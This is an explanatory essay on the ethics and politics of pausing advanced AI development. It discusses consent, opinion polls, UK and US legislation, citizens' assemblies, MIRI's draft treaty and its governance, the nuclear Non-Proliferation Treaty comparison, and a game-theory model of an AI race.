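The cost of waiting also depends on what people would have in the meantime. Bostrom's simplest model assumes that without superintelligence, people would keep dying at today's rate. A pause on training would leave existing AI in use, and even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would allow work on medical AI. One reader of Bostrom's paper argued that the choice between superintelligence and no progress is a false one, because narrower AI could bring very large benefits without the autonomy that makes superintelligence dangerous.

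Bostrom partly agrees. He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people now alive could still expect to see it. The extra deaths would equal those from a wait of less than ten years at today's death rates. Another reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change his answer more than almost anything else. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as a further reason to pause as late as possible, when better tools would be available.

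Existing AI wouldn't make up for everything lost in a pause. Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among the drawbacks of their own treaty, and its limits on training would probably hold back some models that doctors and scientists would have used. Today's models may also be unable to do what Bostrom hopes superintelligence will do, and some patients will die before any new treatment reaches them. But a pause would free much of the money companies now spend on larger training runs, and governments that asked the sick to wait could tax some of it to fund research on the diseases killing them.

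## Who has the right to decide

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a risky heart operation, but a patient can refuse an operation. If a superintelligence escaped its developers' control, nobody could opt out, not even people who had never used AI or had voted against building it. People could not opt out of a pause either. A cancer patient who would accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction for the chance of a cure would have to wait with everyone else.

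### Consent to a risk that everyone shares

In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* similarly argued in 2023 that a handful of chief executives had decided on everyone's behalf that AGI should exist, and that public debate had moved straight on to how to control it.

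Requiring every person's consent can't work, because it gives the decision to whoever prefers the default. One person could forever block a launch that needed everyone's consent, and one company could block a pause that needed it.

For ordinary dangers, the person who creates the risk needs permission. Someone needs a licence to store dynamite in a cellar, but the neighbours don't need one to live without dynamite next door. By that reasoning, AI developers need the public's permission to continue, and no one's permission is needed for a pause. A defender of the developers could answer that companies impose small risks on strangers all the time, as airlines do without asking the people under a flight path. But airlines fly under government rules, and the risk to people on the ground is tiny.

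The cancer patient has a better answer to the dynamite comparison. The neighbors don't benefit from the dynamite, but she wants what the developer hopes to sell, and a pause would stop the developer from selling it. Calling inaction the default doesn't remove that harm. Neither side can therefore claim the consent of everyone it affects, and the most either can offer is a fair way to decide.

### What polls show

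Campaigners often cite polls as evidence that the public has refused consent. In a survey of about 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. In the same survey, 73 per cent supported robust regulation and only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because the other 95 per cent must include people who would build it under rules and people with no opinion.

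Because the institute campaigns for a prohibition, polls by other organisations help check its findings. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll as support for the 64 per cent figure. But Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,415 adults in May 2023 whether AI posed risks to humanity, and 61 per cent thought it did. Someone can believe that and still want companies to build superintelligence.

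Polls in 2026 show wide support for slowing AI down. In September the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive firm. It found 68 per cent in favour of Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence, and 25 per cent against. Among Republicans, 63 per cent were in favour.

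In a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China (*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News, 2026). The United States can slow down and still stay ahead for long only if China slows down too. But in a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 respondents for the AI Policy Institute, reported by Vox, majorities rejected all five versions of the argument about beating China. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the wording probably explains some of the difference.

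Public support for slowing AI does not come mainly from fear of extinction. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent of respondents saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, while 65 per cent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). This gives some support to Dean Ball's prediction that voters would press an AI safety agency to protect jobs as well.

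These polls measure support for a goal, but the liberty objection is mostly about the means. The published questions don't cover tracking software on chips, interviews with researchers, foreign inspectors in American data centres or air strikes on a country that refuses to stop. People often like a policy less once a pollster mentions its drawbacks. In a better survey, people would choose between two or three complete policy packages, each described with its penalties and its expected effect on the risk. All the respondents were also American, and Americans are about 4 per cent of the people whom superintelligence would affect.

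### What a majority owes the people it outvotes

If two-thirds of voters would accept a pause and its enforcement, that would weaken the claim that a small clique wants power, because some 100 million people would support the policy. But it wouldn't show that officials would use their powers well, because popular governments have abused emergency powers too.

A majority vote for a pause would do least to answer the objection that a pause is wrong in principle. Mill feared the tyranny of the majority as much as that of kings, and a majority has no right to ban a religion. But the same limit applies to a vote to go ahead. If 70 per cent of people voted to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone, the other 30 per cent could fairly say that nobody had the right to risk their lives.

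Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem, because it protects whichever side favours the status quo. If starting a pause took two-thirds of the vote, 34 per cent of voters could keep the AI race going, and if lifting a pause took two-thirds, the same share could keep it in place for decades. The Statement's condition of "strong public buy-in" sets a similarly high bar for lifting a pause, which would be fairer if people had voted for the pause in the first place.

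About 155 million Americans voted in 2024. If a quarter of them opposed a pause, as in the Data for Progress poll, nearly 39 million people would live under a restriction they had rejected. Even though they lost the vote, the law should restrict them no more than the danger requires, and lawmakers should have to vote on it again at fixed intervals so that opponents have regular chances to overturn it. Terminally ill opponents might ask for an exemption, since a 2018 American law already lets some patients try drugs that regulators haven't approved, but that law covers only risks to the patients themselves.

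Opponents of a pause need to be able to change people's minds, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would make this harder by forbidding researchers to publish some kinds of AI research. A scientist who found a training method that made models safer might be unable to publish the evidence that would persuade voters to end the pause. Governments could reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers examine such work in private and publish their conclusions.

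### Parliaments and citizens chosen by lot

Legislatures usually settle conflicts like this. On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 members of the two houses then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers.

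Their support is broad but small. About 5 per cent of Parliament's roughly 1,400 members signed, and the peers among the signatories are unelected. The government opposed the bill, whose second reading was due on 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it as unlikely to get much further, since bills from individual members rarely become law. Sobel has also joined a looser coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians who call superintelligence a threat to national security and want binding rules on the most powerful AI.

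Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) notes that ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the bill. The group also published the letter. Campaigners who object when Anthropic circulates its own bill in Congress should accept the same scrutiny of their lobbying, though ControlAI has no product that the law would protect.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in that month's elections, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, wants a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda on the first day, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (The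 Standard, 2026).

A law pausing AI is unlikely to pass soon in the United States. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports. A president who vetoed a popular pause would be using a constitutional power, but he would also be overruling the majority that wanted it.

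Even a perfectly representative Congress would speak only for Americans. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both governments and AI companies. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues that rivals will slow down only if someone they all trust can confirm that the others are slowing down too. Evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

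Ireland's experience gives citizens' assemblies some credibility. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the country loosen its constitutional ban on abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to repeal the ban the following year. France's experience is less encouraging. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them.

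A global assembly would be harder to run and easier to ignore. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. Chinese members might not feel free to disagree with their government. Whoever picked the experts and framed the question would have a lot of influence, and the two countries with the most computing power could disregard an answer they disliked. But the assembly could show which risks and kinds of enforcement people from many countries would accept after hearing the arguments, which no poll has done. Its recommendation would also be more convincing evidence of public support than a petition.

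### Two countries deciding for the rest

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its draft treaty gives power to an Executive Council that, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. About four-fifths of humanity would live in countries without a seat, and only the roughly 4 per cent who live in the United States could vote out a government that had one.

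Scher and colleagues would let the Council's two members, the United States and China, amend the treaty for everyone else. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Council would not have to adopt them. It would invite all treaty members to a review conference every three years, and it could let selected countries join its debates without a vote. The treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with the United States and China, while other members would have no right to full access.

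Scher and colleagues say that the Council is modeled on the board behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That board, which oversees the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors, has 35 member countries, so the resemblance is slight. They argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and they expect governments to negotiate any further seats.

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already has a broader design. Article III describes a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the treaty's members elect. A conference in which each country had one vote would set policy and the budget. This would be slower, and it would give Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, the same vote as India, but most governments would have some way to resist a decision.

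Taiwan shows how unequal the two-country version could be. Its factories make most of the world's AI chips, so the treaty couldn't work without it, but most governments don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material. Taiwan would then have no vote, while China, which claims the island as its territory, would have a veto and receive the inspectors' reports on Taiwan's most important industry.

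#### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967. The other parties agreed never to acquire one in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, but all five still have the bomb. India refused to sign because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

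MIRI's draft treaty is fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in one respect, since it would forbid everyone to build superintelligence, including the two countries in charge. But its members would not have an equal say in making and enforcing the rules. The draft would also deny ordinary members some leverage that countries without nuclear weapons had under the NPT. That treaty initially lasted 25 years, and the nuclear powers had to win those countries' support in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. The AI treaty would have unlimited duration from the start.

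#### Countries that refuse

Under the draft, only members could own or make AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence. In a post on countries that stay outside, MIRI lists incentives to join, including access to members' data centres for beneficial uses, technical help and a smaller share of the costs for poorer countries. Countries that refused would also face import bans on their AI services, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

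It isn't clear how freely a country would be consenting if it joined for these reasons. International law voids a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but doesn't treat ordinary economic pressure the same way, so a threat to cut off chips would probably be lawful. A threat to bomb a data centre in a country that hasn't signed the treaty is much more doubtful, because that country never agreed to the treaty's rules on force. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence and argue that the speed of the danger may justify acting first, but many governments reject such a broad reading of that right.

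Yudkowsky and Soares expect few nations to reject a ban. Their answer to "Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is "Not if they understand the threat". They concede that a leader might gamble if AI offered a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, but they think those odds are badly wrong. They also think a war to stop a country from taking that gamble could be justified.

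But a government could understand the argument and still believe the 5 per cent estimate, which is close to the median expert forecast. If its people died young of curable diseases, Bostrom's calculations would even favour accepting the risk. Treating every refusal as a mistake leaves no room for honest disagreement. The same poor country could complain just as strongly about a world without a treaty, in which American and Chinese companies would gamble with its people's lives without asking them either.

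### Would governments keep a pause out of self-interest?

A treaty takes less force to uphold if its members want to comply. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in October 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that Alibaba had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. On this view, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so any pause would collapse because countries would cheat.

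*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 paper, tests this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Two of its seven contributors, Aguirre and Risto Uuk, work for the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two states each decide once whether to pause or race. Pausing makes AI completely safe but slower to build. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if that state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control is worth −C to both states. So C is 2 if a government thinks losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win would be good.

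When two equally advanced states compete in a contest where the loser gets nothing and the technology is fairly predictable, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause. If one secretly races, its chance rises to about 82 per cent, but it also risks catastrophe. By the paper's formulas, if the rival pauses, racing is worse than pausing once C exceeds about 1.6. If the rival races, pausing is better than racing only if C exceeds about 8.9.

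Between those values, each state wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does. Each state's decision then depends on how confident it is that its rival has really paused. The same formulas give the level of confidence it needs in order to pause.

| C, the cost of losing control compared with a safe win | Confidence needed that the rival is pausing |
|---|---|
| 1 | no confidence is enough, so it races |
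| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | none, so it pauses anyway |

Landemore reaches a similar conclusion using Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare instead. Inspections help by giving each side a reason to stay. The table suggests that inspections matter most to governments that are only moderately worried, while very worried governments could accept weaker ones.

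The American Enterprise Institute is still right about a pause by one country alone, which would require a very high C. Its objection is also stronger when one country is behind. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both sides made the same choice, it would join a mutual pause at any C, but the country behind would cheat unless C exceeded about 3.6.

The model's 15 per cent is a rough figure from surveys of experts. The model includes no inspections, no punishment for cheating, and no third country that could join the race. It also treats a state as a single decision-maker, although a president who faces an election may care more about the next two years. Because a state that pauses can still win, the model describes a slow and careful route to superintelligence. It doesn't show that governments would accept a permanent ban on building it.

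The paper argues that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, and cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and Britain's summit that year. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. His government may therefore rate C much lower than its citizens do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 Americans in the September poll wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Fewer than half thought competing with China was as important.
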